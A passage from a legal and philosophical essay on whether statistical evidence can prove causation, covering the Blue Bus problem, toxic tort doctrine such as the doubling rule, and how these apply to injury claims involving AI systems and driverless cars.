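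Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and they cannot make its rules stricter or looser except where it allows them to. For example, they may under certain conditions exclude the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. An EU directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so if a country misses the deadline, a person injured by an AI system there would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

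## Whether statistics alone can prove a case

A claimant who proves that an AI system was defective still has to prove that the defect caused her injury. Sometimes the only evidence of causation is statistics about a group. Judges and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such statistics can be enough, mostly using the example of a bus accident.

### The Blue Bus

At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to swerve into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair." Only Rapid Transit had a franchise to run a bus line on that street, and its timetable had a bus leaving at 12:45 on a half-hour trip that would have passed her.

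The trial judge ruled against her without letting the jury consider the case, and the state's highest court agreed. Justice Spalding (1945), in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, pointed out that a private or chartered bus could also have been using the street. At most, he wrote, "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" the view that the bus was Rapid Transit's, but the jury needed evidence that could give it an "actual belief" that it was. He borrowed an example from an earlier case: most men do not die of cancer, but that doesn't prove that a particular man died of something else.

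Nobody in Smith's case put a number on the chances. Scholars later supplied one, and *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) gives a typical version. A bus negligently injures someone at night, nobody sees its color, and the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. Both sides agree about everything else. Most American courts would rule against the claimant, and most people who hear the story think the courts would be right, even though an 80% chance should easily satisfy the civil standard of more likely than not.

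The risk of error can't be the only reason courts reject statistical evidence. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of a bus accident. In one, there is no witness, but the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses. In the other, a witness who is right 70% of the time says the bus belonged to Blue Bus. Relying on either kind of evidence, a court would blame the wrong company in about 30 cases out of 100, but courts accept the testimony and reject the market share.

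Another well-known example shows why accepting the figures can seem unfair. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators but sold only 499 tickets, so the probability that any given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%. If that probability is enough for the organizers to win a lawsuit against one spectator, they could win against all 1,000. Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, calculates that if tickets cost $1, the organizers would collect $1,000 when they are owed $501, and $499 of it would come from spectators who had already paid.

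Psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments. According to Krauss, they have ruled out the simplest explanations, such as people misunderstanding the standard of proof or not believing the probability is high enough. One team found that mock jurors resist statistical evidence most when they can easily picture someone else being responsible. The reluctance largely disappears when the probability reaches 99.9%.

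Real courts are less consistent than the hypothetical suggests. *Statistical Evidence* (Enoch and Fisher, 2013) describes a Michigan case about a yellow truck with a Hertz logo. Hertz owned 90% of such trucks, and the appeals court presumed that it owned this one. The evidence was not purely statistical, though, because someone saw the logo. In Illinois, a man was injured when a bolt broke on an aircraft he had built from a kit. One supplier had made 90% of the kit company's bolts, and an appeals court let the claim against that supplier go ahead.

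### What market share might lack

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in the 1980s that good evidence has a causal link to the fact it is supposed to prove. If a witness says she saw a blue bus, the color of the bus helped cause her testimony. The Blue Bus Company's market share existed before the accident and had no causal link to it. This account works best as an explanation of why we trust witnesses and physical traces, such as blue paint on a dented door.

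Thomson's account works poorly for evidence that rules out everyone else. Suppose the only other bus company in town can prove that all its buses were in the garage that night. The accident did not cause them to be there, so on her account this evidence has the same flaw as evidence of market share, yet almost anyone would find it conclusive. Thomson also admitted that she found it very hard to say why a causal link should be a condition of liability.

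Enoch and colleagues instead require a court's finding to be sensitive to the truth, meaning that the court probably wouldn't have made the finding if it were false. They illustrate this with a lottery. If your ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, you don't know from the odds alone that you lost, even after the draw. Now suppose your ticket had a one-in-a-thousand chance, but you have read the winning numbers in a newspaper and they aren't yours. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you won is again one in a million, but now you know you lost, because the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers if you had won.

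The witness to the bus accident is like the newspaper in that she would probably not have said the bus was Blue if it had belonged to another company. The market share would have been the same whichever company owned the bus, so a court relying on it would have blamed the Blue Bus Company either way.

Enoch and colleagues themselves raise the most damaging objection. They ask whether you would want your children to live under a criminal justice system that convicts only on evidence of the right philosophical kind or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They say that choosing the first would be a fetish. They conclude that sensitivity explains our discomfort with market share but does not by itself justify a legal rule, and they look for the justification in incentives.

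Martin Smith, a philosopher unrelated to the case, thinks a verdict should rest on evidence that would need an explanation if it misled us. If a witness swears that the bus was Blue and it was actually Red, we want to know what went wrong, such as whether the light was bad or she was lying. If we conclude from market share that the bus was Blue and we are wrong, there is nothing to explain, because one bus in five was not Blue and this was one of them. Smith's account deals well with very long odds, because nobody has to explain why a particular lottery ticket won, however many were sold.

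Smith's standard has trouble with DNA evidence for the same reason. In a "cold hit," the police find a suspect by searching a database, and the match is the only evidence against him. Appeals courts have upheld convictions in such cases because a chance match is so improbable. Smith acknowledges that his standard would block these convictions. To avoid this result, Enoch and Fisher suggest that jurors treat guilt as the best explanation of the match instead of reasoning from the suspect's membership of a group. That may justify relying on DNA evidence, but it would not justify all the other statistical evidence that courts accept.

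### The case for accepting statistical proof

Krauss disagrees with the starting point of this search. Trials are mainly for finding out what happened, so courts should give relevant evidence its full weight unless there is a strong reason not to. Philosophers have not shown that defendants are entitled to a verdict based on knowledge, even if they are right that market share can't give a jury knowledge. Krauss quotes model civil instructions from several federal circuits that require jurors to decide only whether a claim is more likely true than not.

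Courts also rely on statistics more than philosophers acknowledge. In employment discrimination cases, a claimant may compare the people a company hired with the qualified people it could have hired. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, workers at a meat plant sued over unpaid time spent putting on and taking off protective gear, and the Supreme Court let them use average times to show how much each was owed. Without such evidence, many people with good claims would get nothing.

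Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, bases the argument on fairness to the injured person. He considers cases where someone has clearly suffered a wrong, the culprit must be one of a known group, and no ordinary evidence can show which one. British workers with mesothelioma, a disease caused by asbestos, often could not show whose fibers had made them ill because several employers had negligently exposed them. In 2002 the House of Lords decided that letting every employer escape liability would be a worse injustice than making one pay for an illness it might not have caused. American courts dealt with a similar problem over a pregnancy drug by making manufacturers pay according to market share.

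Ross admits an important difference. All the employers had been negligent, so the court risked only making a negligent employer pay for someone else's harm. In the bus case, only one company's driver was careless on the night, and the court may blame a company that did nothing wrong. He offers two replies:

- If the companies take similar care, they impose similar risks per bus, and sharing the cost between them roughly reflects those risks.
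- A company that could easily have fitted its buses with trackers, and chose not to, is partly responsible for the missing evidence.

The point about trackers is more persuasive, though it would not have helped Betty Smith in 1941. Ross would also have the companies split the damages by market share, so his argument lends less support to a verdict that makes the Blue Bus Company pay them all.

He is surely right that the objection to statistics has limits. In another example of his, a single company runs the only regular bus service on a route, and camera data show that just one in 10,000 buses there is privately owned. Refusing to hold that company liable would be very strange, even though the evidence is only statistical. This example is closer than the 80% version to what happened in Winthrop, since Rapid Transit had the only franchise on Main Street, but Smith had no data on how many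 other buses used the street.

### Sridharan's puzzle

Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, argues that the usual explanations fail because courts already accept evidence that is just as statistical as market share. He compares the Blue Bus case with one about an invented disease, blue lung. For more than 20 years, a company has illegally released fumes known to cause the disease. Maria, who lives nearby, develops it. Her doctor testifies that the fumes very probably caused her illness and that any other cause is extremely unlikely. The company admits negligence but disputes causation, and the court finds for Maria. Few people object to this verdict, and real courts reach similar ones in toxic tort cases, which concern harm from drugs, chemicals and other dangerous substances.

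The claimant in such a case has to prove both general and specific causation. General causation means that the substance can cause this kind of illness in people. Claimants usually prove it with studies of groups, and some courts give special weight to a doubling of the risk. Specific causation means that the substance caused this claimant's illness. To show this, a doctor typically carries out a "differential etiology," listing the plausible causes of the illness and eliminating as many as possible.

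The studies are obviously statistical. Sridharan's more surprising claim is that the doctor's testimony is too. She doesn't trace a path from the company's chimney to Maria's lungs. She makes the other plausible causes less likely, which makes the fumes more likely by comparison, and she doesn't investigate the far-fetched ones at all. He then applies each explanation of the Blue Bus to her testimony:

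- Thomson requires a causal link between the evidence and something distinctive about what the defendant did. But if a rare natural cause had produced the same illness, the doctor would have examined the same lungs and given the same testimony.
- Enoch and colleagues require that the court would probably have decided differently if the company had not caused the illness. With a rare natural cause, the doctor would still have blamed the fumes, and the court would still have believed her.
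- Martin Smith requires that a mistake would need explaining. If a small fraction of cases have some other cause, nobody has to explain why Maria's is one of them.

So if any of these requirements were a condition of legal proof, courts would be wrong to decide toxic tort cases as they do. Sridharan thinks it more likely that the requirements don't explain what courts are doing, though someone could instead call for the courts to change.

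His argument slightly underrates the doctor's testimony. If smoking had caused Maria's illness, a competent doctor would probably have found out that she smoked and testified differently. The doctor's opinion is therefore insensitive only to causes she can't check for. In reply to a similar suggestion, Sridharan says that market share is also tied to the particular case, since we have to know where the accident happened and that a bus was involved. That is true, but those facts rule out very little, whereas a good medical history can rule out most of the ways the company might be innocent. His puzzle is hardest to escape for diseases whose causes are mostly unknown, because the doctor can eliminate little and has to rely on the group figures.

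### Direct and indirect evidence

Sridharan's own solution relies on the distinction lawyers already draw between direct and indirect evidence. Direct evidence, if true, establishes a fact without further inference, while indirect evidence leaves the jury to infer the fact. He classes the testimony of Maria's doctor as direct because she answers the question before the court, whether the fumes probably caused the illness, and the jurors only have to decide whether to believe her. The bus company's 80% market share is indirect because, to find the company liable, jurors also have to assume that it runs buses on that street, that no out-of-town bus was passing through, and that its drivers are no better trained than anyone else's.

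Jurors may draw on common knowledge but may not supply facts like these themselves. A defendant can cross-examine a doctor, and the judge can exclude her testimony if her methods are unsound, but nobody can cross-examine a juror's private reasoning. Sridharan adds that claimants choose the figures that suit them, so an 80% market share may be the most favorable figure the claimant could find.

He also suggests that a juror might be only 70% sure that a bus was involved, and would then not think the company more likely than not to be liable. That conclusion doesn't follow, because 80% of 70% is 56%, which is still more than half. But one more doubt of the same size would lower the figure to 39%, so his general point about unstated assumptions holds.

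The solution fits the real case well. The Massachusetts court objected that a chartered bus might have been on Main Street and that Smith had no evidence to rule this out. In 1929, the same court had upheld liability based on a doctor's testimony that the defendant's negligence was "the probable cause" of an injury. It did not generally object to reasoning from probability if a qualified witness had done the reasoning.

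It fits the hypothetical less well, because both sides there agree on most of the missing facts. Suppose the claimant hires a transport analyst who checks the routes, the out-of-town traffic and each company's accident record, and then testifies that the bus was probably Blue. Her testimony answers the court's question and the company can cross-examine her, so by Sridharan's reasoning it should be enough. Many people would still hesitate. Sridharan does say that jurors should not rely on an expert who merely repeats the market share, and that a doctor who knows only the group studies has not proved specific causation. But then the important thing is how much the expert checked, and calling her evidence direct adds little. The word "direct" also fits poorly, since a doctor's opinion about cause is itself an inference.

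His proposal is more convincing as a rule about who should do the reasoning. If a verdict depends on reasoning from a group statistic to one person's injury, a witness should present that reasoning in open court, where the other side can challenge it.

### Whether statistical proof weakens the incentive to take care

Enoch and colleagues base their practical objection on an argument that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about evidence of a defendant's character. They imagine a man called John deciding whether to buy a ticket at a stadium. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, he will lose in court even if he pays. If almost everyone has paid, the same kind of figure will clear him even if he climbs the fence. Since paying doesn't change the verdict in either case, the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

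If market share decides bus cases, the largest company pays for other companies' accidents, but its own care still makes a difference. Suppose Blue runs 80% of the buses and Red runs 20%, and every year there are 100 negligent accidents in which nobody can identify the bus. Blue causes 80 and Red causes 20, and each accident does $100,000 of damage.

| | Courts reject market share | Courts accept market share |
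|---|---|---|
| Blue pays | $0 | $10 million |
| Red pays | $0 | $0 |
| Blue saves by preventing one of its accidents | $0 | $100,000 |
| Red saves by preventing one of its accidents | $0 | $0 |

When courts accept market-share evidence, Blue pays $2 million a year for accidents that Red caused. Once an accident has happened, it makes no difference whether Blue was careful, which is the point of the John example. But Blue pays for every accident, so it has a strong reason to prevent its own by taking care. When courts reject market-share evidence, neither company has any financial reason to prevent accidents of this kind. On these numbers, accepting the statistics gives better incentives than rejecting them. Enoch and colleagues concede that bus companies' incentives are more complicated than John's.

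Accepting market share as proof causes other problems. Red can neglect its brakes without being held liable, as long as nobody identifies its buses. Blue could split into two companies with 40% of the buses each. No company would then be more likely than not to have caused any particular accident.

The rule also gives the wrong result if Blue becomes much safer. Suppose better training cuts Blue's accidents from 80 to 15 while Red still has 20. A court that looks only at the number of buses will blame Blue for all 35, although Red caused most of them. To avoid this, the court has to let Blue prove its safety record, which would lower the estimated probability that Blue caused a given accident to 43%.

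Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021), in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, argue that Enoch and colleagues are wrong about incentives in important ways. They also find a much better incentive-based case for statistical proof in toxic torts than in the Blue Bus case. The two might differ because a polluter that releases less poison makes fewer people ill and faces fewer claims, and there may be no rival polluter whose victims it also has to pay for. If courts required individual proof for an illness that leaves no trace of its cause, the polluter might never pay at all.

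### When a claimant relies on statistics about an AI system

The made-up system cuts serious injuries from 100 to 60. If researchers somehow established that it caused 40 of those 60, the probability that it caused a particular user's injury would be two in three, provided we knew nothing else about that user.

An AI injury case is more like blue lung than the Blue Bus, because everyone knows whose system it was and the dispute is over whether the user would have been injured anyway. The incentives are also closer to those in a toxic tort case, since a developer that makes its system safer will face fewer injured users. But Sridharan would not accept a two-in-three figure alone. An expert would also have to examine what happened to the particular user and explain why the system was the probable cause.

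With driverless cars, an injured person can usually offer evidence about her own crash. The car records what its sensors detected and what it did, and engineers can rerun the crash with a simulated human driver. A good simulation should show whether a human would have crashed too, whereas the fleet's crash rate would be the same either way. The simulation is only as reliable as its model of the human driver, but the developer can challenge that model in court.

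Ross's point about trackers applies strongly here. An injured pedestrian can't record what a car's software was doing, while the developer can do so cheaply. If the developer deletes the logs or never keeps them, a court has a good reason to let the claimant fill the gap with statistics. The European Union's new directive similarly presumes that a product is defective if the company defies a disclosure order.

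Cases involving chatbots are harder to prove because, even if the developer has the full transcript of a conversation, it does not show what the user would have done without that conversation.

### When a developer relies on its safety record

Developers could also rely on statistics. Waymo, for example, could argue that its software probably did not cause a particular injury because its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This would be weaker evidence than the Blue Bus Company's market share, which gives an 80% probability for the fact in dispute. Waymo's figure compares how often crashes happen, so it does not give the probability that the software caused a crash that has already happened. The figure would be 82% whether human drivers would have avoided all of the fleet's injury crashes or none of them.

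The record also fails each test that philosophers have used against market-share evidence. The crash did not produce the record, the record would look almost the same if the software were to blame, and an injury caused by a car from a very safe fleet would need no special explanation. Sridharan's warning about selection also applies, because a developer will choose the benchmark that makes it look best.

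If courts accepted such a record as a complete answer, a developer would be like John in a crowd where nearly everyone had paid. Unlike John, who can hardly affect the figures for the whole crowd, a developer earns its own safety record and would have good reason to build one. But once the record was good enough, fixing one more fault would make little difference to what the developer paid in damages. Geistfeld's proposal to judge driverless cars by a fixed crash rate has the same weakness.

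A developer rarely needs its system's average results to win on causation, because the claimant has the burden of proof and normally loses if neither side has any evidence about the event itself. The average results are more useful for rebutting a claimant's own statistics, just as Blue could use its accident record to rebut an argument based on how many buses it runs.

Statistical evidence is also useful when the question before the court is about frequencies. Enoch and Fisher cite Jonathan Koehler's survey of appeals court decisions, in which he found judges more willing to consider group figures when a case seemed to have a statistical structure, or when individual evidence was impossible to get. Whether a safer version of an AI system would have reduced injuries overall is a statistical question, and a court can't answer it from the log of a single crash. A court could therefore rely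 on a comparison of two software releases to decide whether the design was defective, and still need separate evidence that the defect injured this claimant.

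## How toxic tort courts get from group risk to one person

Claimants in drug and chemical cases rarely have direct evidence of what caused their own illness. American courts have spent about 50 years working out what claimants can use instead, which is usually a combination of studies of groups and a process of elimination for the individual patient.

Section 28 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* puts the burden of proving causation on the claimant. Comment c to that section, in a draft from the early 2000s, explains why this burden is so heavy in cases about toxic substances. When a passenger breaks a leg in a collision, the cause is obvious because the injury is immediate, collisions are known to break bones, and usually nothing else could have done it. A cancer, by contrast, may appear decades after the exposure. Doctors can't observe the biological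 steps that led to it, and the known causes may explain only a fraction of cases. Only a few diseases are the "signature" of one substance, meaning that nothing else causes them.

Until about the early 1980s, courts generally accepted a qualified expert's opinion that a substance had caused the illness as enough evidence of causation. Judges became more suspicious during the lawsuits over Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam, and Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and began to examine the studies behind the opinions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Bendectin case, the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable expert testimony from juries. As a result, judges decide many toxic tort cases before trial. If the judge excludes the claimant's only expert on causation, the claimant has no evidence of causation left and loses.

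### Can the substance cause the disease at all?

General causation means that a substance can cause a disease in people in general. To study it, researchers compare how often the disease occurs in people who were exposed to the substance and people who weren't. They call a difference an association. They usually can't run an experiment, because nobody may deliberately give people a suspected poison, so they observe people who were exposed anyway.

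An association can arise by chance, from a flaw in the study or from confounding, where something else about the exposed group explains the difference. To judge whether an association is causal, epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, typically use a list of considerations that Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. They ask, for example, how strong the association is, whether different studies agree and whether larger doses go with more disease. The American Law Institute stresses that no formula combines the answers and that reasonable scientists can disagree about the same studies.

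Scientists disagree about taking acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, during pregnancy. In the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co.* (2026), families claim that the drug, taken during pregnancy, caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children. In 2021, 13 scientists and clinicians, supported by 78 other signatories, called for pregnant women to use the drug cautiously, though they did not conclude that it causes either condition. Other scientists replied that such advice might lead women to take something less safe or to leave pain and fever untreated. Untreated fever can itself harm a fetus. The Food and Drug Administration has tracked the issue since 2014 without finding that the drug causes either condition.

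Most courts do not require epidemiological studies. These studies are expensive, and for a disease that takes 20 years to develop, nobody can do one until people have become ill. But courts are much less flexible when a large body of research suggests that the product is harmless.

### Merrell Dow v. Havner and the doubling rule

Specific causation concerns whether a substance caused the claimant's own disease. Even if a drug causes a disease in some people, others who take it would have developed the disease anyway, and a group study doesn't show which patients became ill because of the drug.

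The best-known attempt to use group risk to decide what caused one person's injury is *Merrell Dow v. Havner*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 1997. Kelly Havner was born with a limb defect after her mother took Bendectin, and a jury found for the family. The court, in an opinion by Justice Owen, held that the evidence of causation was legally insufficient.

The court gave a hypothetical example of a condition that occurs in 6 of every 1,000 people who do not take a drug. If it occurs in 9 of every 1,000 who do, the drug accounts for 3 of the 9 cases and other causes for 6. Something other than the drug therefore probably caused the condition in any one of the nine patients. If it occurs in more than 12 of every 1,000 who take the drug, the drug accounts for more than half of the cases, and a patient may be able to show that the drug probably caused her condition.

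| Cases per 1,000 who take the drug | Relative risk | Cases due to the drug | Probability that the drug caused a given case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 13 | 2.17 | 7 | 54% |

The relative risk is the rate among those exposed divided by the rate among those not exposed, so 9 in 1,000 against 6 in 1,000 gives 1.5. The last column divides the extra cases by all the cases in the exposed group:

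(9 − 6) ÷ 9 = 1 − 6/9 = 33%

Since 6/9 is 1 divided by the relative risk, the general formula is:

probability of causation = 1 − 1 ÷ relative risk

The result exceeds 50% when the relative risk exceeds 2, which is where the doubling rule comes from. A relative risk of exactly 2 is not enough, because the civil standard requires a probability above 50%.

This reasoning is close to what courts reject in the Blue Bus case. The drug corresponds to one bus company, and all other causes of the disease correspond to its competitor. The reasoning treats the claimant as someone picked at random from the exposed people who became ill. It also assumes that the drug never prevents the disease in anyone. Statisticians have criticized this and other assumptions behind it.

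Besides statistical evidence, the Texas court required a claimant to show that she resembled the people in the studies. She had to have taken the same substance at a comparable or higher dose and become ill after a similar interval. If other plausible causes could be ruled out, she had to rule them out with reasonable certainty. The court added that a relative risk above 2 was not a "litmus test" and that a single study would not be enough.

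The rule is harsh when the risk falls just below the threshold. If a million people took the drug in the court's example, it would cause 3,000 cases, and none of those patients could prove a claim from the group figures.

### Ruling out other causes

A claimant can improve on the group figures with a differential etiology, in which an expert rules out other possible causes of her disease. Many courts call this a "differential diagnosis," but doctors use that term for working out which disease a patient has, and here the disease is already known.

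In *Differential Etiology*, Sanders, Faigman and colleagues describe a method with three steps. The expert confirms the diagnosis, "rules in" the substance by showing that it can cause the disease, and then "rules out" competing causes for this patient. Lawyers invented differential etiology, although the name sounds scientific, and most scientists have never used the term "specific causation." A doctor who is excellent at diagnosing diabetes has no special training in determining why one patient got it.

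The figures in *Havner* can illustrate what elimination adds. Of the nine cases among every 1,000 people who took the drug, six had other causes. Suppose a rare genetic condition accounts for four of those six, the drug's effect does not depend on it, and a test shows that the claimant doesn't have it. That leaves two cases from other causes and three from the drug:

3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 60%

So this claimant's probability can exceed 50% even though the relative risk in the studies was only 1.5. But if the genetic condition accounts for only one of the six cases, the same test leaves five unexplained cases, and the probability is 3 ÷ 8, or 38%. Elimination therefore helps little with diseases whose causes are mostly unknown, however careful the doctor is.

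Ruling out other possible causes is a way to estimate how strongly the evidence supports one cause over all the others, including those nobody has discovered. Sanders and colleagues complain that lawyers and courts treat it as deduction, as if eliminating the alternatives one by one must reveal the true cause. Elimination also usually can't show that the substance is capable of causing the illness at all. The American Law Institute allows exceptions, such as a reaction that starts soon after exposure, stops when the exposure stops and returns when it resumes.

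Some causes should not be ruled out, because they act together with the exposure. The Institute gives the example of Brett, who worked with asbestos, smoked and developed lung cancer. Asbestos alone multiplies his risk by 5, smoking alone by 12, and the two together by 60. For every 60 cases among people like Brett, 12 would have occurred without the asbestos. The asbestos was a necessary part of the other 48, or 80%, so an expert would be wrong to blame the cancer on smoking just because smoking is the larger risk factor.

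### The Lipitor cases

Pfizer's statin Lipitor lowers cholesterol, which helps prevent heart attacks. It also appears to raise the risk of type 2 diabetes slightly, and thousands of women sued Pfizer.

Sanders and colleagues open with an example based loosely on one of the plaintiffs, whom they call Ms. Jones. Her cholesterol rose whenever she stopped taking Lipitor and fell when she started again, which is good evidence that the drug was helping her. No comparable evidence linked the drug to her diabetes. She had a high body-mass index, high blood pressure and a diabetic parent, and she was at an age when diabetes becomes more common. Because she had all of these risk factors, her expert could not rule them out as causes.

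In the real case, the federal district court in South Carolina excluded the expert's opinion in 2015 because the relative risks in the studies were below 2 and she had no reliable way to tell whether Lipitor had caused a patient's diabetes or the patient would have developed it anyway. A relative risk below 2 did not by itself rule out her opinion, but the judge wanted evidence beyond the studies and the fact that the patient had taken the drug before she became ill. A federal appeals court upheld the outcome in 2018, ending the litigation in Pfizer's favor.

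If the studies were right about the risk, Lipitor probably did give some of these women diabetes, but the court could not tell which ones. The more other risk factors a woman had, the harder it was to prove her case, although a drug that adds to an existing risk may well do most of its damage among women who are already vulnerable.

### A threshold or a starting point

Courts disagree about what to do when the relative risk is below 2 and the claimant has other evidence.

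Some courts use the doubling rule as a threshold. When the *Daubert* case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court required the families to show that children whose mothers took Bendectin were "more than twice as likely" to have the birth defects in question. In a footnote, it said a lower figure might be enough when combined with other evidence about the individual. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* collects this and similar rulings.

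Texas has been stricter. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al*, Justice Hecht (2011) applied *Havner* to the painkiller Vioxx and overturned a family's award because their studies did not meet its requirements. In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific*, the Texas Supreme Court (2014) set aside a verdict for the family of a man who had died of mesothelioma. The majority required proof of the level of asbestos exposure at which the risk doubles. The dissent objected that even low exposure can cause this disease. A concurring opinion answered that the standard of proof is the same for every disease. It reasoned that if small amounts of asbestos are dangerous, studies will show a doubled risk at those amounts, and the claimant need only prove an exposure of that size.

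In its draft of comment c, the American Law Institute accepts the arithmetic as a reasonable way to get a case to the jury but calls any fixed threshold "usually inappropriate." The relative risk in a study is an average over people with different doses, ages and medical histories. A claimant with a heavier exposure and no other risk factors may have a good case even when the relative risk is 1.5, while someone with a lighter exposure and several other risk factors may have a weak case when it is 3.

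The Institute has the better argument about probability. A court that applies a threshold treats the first estimate as final and ignores anything a doctor might learn about the patient. The best argument for a threshold is practical, since judges find a number much easier to apply than an expert's account of how she weighed ten risk factors. A threshold can also protect useful products from weak claims. Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin in 1983 because of the cost of the lawsuits, and 30 years later the Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination of ingredients for the same use.

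### English courts

An English court applied the doubling rule to contraceptive pills in *XYZ v Schering* (2002). Claimants sued the makers of newer "third-generation" pills over blood clots, some of them fatal. They compared these pills with second-generation pills, which also cause clots, on the basis that women would otherwise have taken those. Both sides accepted that the claims would fail unless the newer pills more than doubled the risk. After hearing weeks of evidence about the studies, the judge put the relative risk at around 1.7, which implies a 41% probability of causation. The claims therefore failed, and the court did not decide whether the pills were defective.

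The choice of comparison mattered a great deal. The relative risk would have been higher compared with taking no pill, but the women were not proposing that alternative. They were in the same position as someone who argues that an AI developer should have released a safer version of its system.

The UK Supreme Court declined to use the doubling rule for mesothelioma in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Enid Costello had worked at a factory where she was negligently exposed to a small amount of asbestos. This raised her risk of the disease from about 24 in a million, from asbestos in the general environment, to about 28 in a million. The 18% increase implies a probability of causation of about 15%, but her estate won full damages.

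The court relied on the exception the House of Lords had made in 2002 for workers with several negligent employers. For mesothelioma, a claimant need only show that the defendant materially increased the risk. The judges disagreed about other diseases. Lord Phillips was willing to consider the doubling rule where the epidemiology was sound, while others, including Lord Rodger, were wary of letting statistics alone prove what happened to one person.

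It seems strange that a 41% chance led to no damages in one case while a 15% chance led to full damages in the other. The results differ because the mesothelioma rule is an exception, which English judges have been reluctant to extend. An AI developer would probably face the ordinary rule.

### The European Union's vaccine case

The most generous approach to proof came in a case about a vaccine that benefits people overall. A Frenchman known as W received three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. He developed symptoms of multiple sclerosis in August and died in 2011. Scientists had neither established nor ruled out a connection between the vaccine and the disease. (In the United States, most claims over vaccine injuries go to a special compensation programme instead.)

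A French appeals court accepted that the circumstances pointed to the vaccine as the cause but found no defect, because the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks in general. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2012, holding that the appeals court should also have asked whether the circumstances of W's own case pointed to a defect. So in France too, a product's good average record did not by itself rule out a defect.

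The case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *W v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) after a second appeals court rejected the claim on causation. The 1985 product liability directive requires the claimant to prove both defect and causation. The Court held that national judges may still find both without support from medical research, if the evidence is serious, specific and consistent. W's evidence was that he became ill soon after the injections, had no personal or family history of the disease, and was one of a significant number of people who had reported it after vaccination. The Court did not decide whether this was enough to prove his claim.

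Timing, the lack of a family history and a large number of reported cases shouldn't be enough to show that a widely used product caused an injury. If millions of people receive a vaccine, some will develop multiple sclerosis in the following weeks by coincidence. Many of them will have no family history of the disease, and many will report their cases. All three kinds of evidence would exist even if the vaccine were harmless. They become persuasive only when the number of cases is compared with the number expected without the vaccine, which again means using the relative risk.

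The Court also refused to let national law presume causation automatically whenever certain facts were present. Even the new directive's presumption of causation, which covers damage that typically results from a defect, would probably not have helped W, because nobody had shown that multiple sclerosis typically results from a defect in the vaccine.

### Rulings and guidance since 2025

Recent US appeals have mostly concerned how closely judges should check an expert's work, and have left the doubling rule unchanged. The background is a 2023 amendment to Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. The amendment makes explicit that whoever offers an expert must show it is more likely than not that the opinion rests on enough facts and applies reliable methods reliably.

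The clearest ruling on specific causation is about the weedkiller Roundup. Peter Engilis sprayed it at his homes for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert ruled out obesity as a cause because a fact sheet of unclear origin listed Engilis as "negative" for it. Under questioning, the expert admitted that he had not examined Engilis and did not know whether he was obese. The expert then relied on his own clinical experience to say that obesity doesn't cause this cancer anyway, which contradicted published research. In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, Judge Christen (2025) upheld the exclusion of the expert's opinion, and the claim failed without it.

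Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had described the rule as favoring admission. Christen wrote that there is no such presumption, although she said the result would have been the same before the amendment. Claimants in the western states now have less room to rely on an expert who hasn't fully ruled out other causes. Engilis's expert needed a sound reason for discounting obesity as a cause, whether or not Engilis was obese.

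In a Fifth Circuit case, Floyd Ruffin helped clean up the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and developed prostate cancer five years later. His expert estimated that exposure at work to a family of chemicals found in crude oil raises the risk of prostate cancer by a factor of 1.5 to 2, which implies a probability of causation of 33% to 50%. Those figures looked weak, so the expert tried to strengthen the case by a process of elimination, arguing that Ruffin's genes were the first "hit" and the oil was the second and necessary one.

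Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Ruffin v. BP Expl. & Prod., Inc.*, did not reach that argument. She refused to adopt BP's proposed rule that an expert must state the minimum harmful dose. An expert must instead show that the chemical can cause the disease at levels a person could realistically encounter. Ruffin's expert still failed on general causation because the chemical family has more than 200 members, probably only one of which was a confirmed carcinogen, and he had not tied Ruffin's exposure to that one.

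The Second Circuit was more welcoming to experts in the acetaminophen cases. In July 2026 it ruled that the trial judge should have admitted three experts who had used accepted methods to interpret studies that scientists disagree about. It upheld the exclusion of two others because one had not properly weighed the Bradford Hill considerations and the other could not explain how he got from the studies to a harmful dose. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, the court told judges to "strike a middle-ground" when they screen experts. Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, objects that the court focused too much on whether the methods were accepted and too little on whether the experts had applied them reliably.

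The decision revives the families' cases only on general causation. They still have to prove that acetaminophen caused autism or ADHD in a particular child. Ruling out other causes will be hard, because both conditions run strongly in families and their causes are largely unknown.

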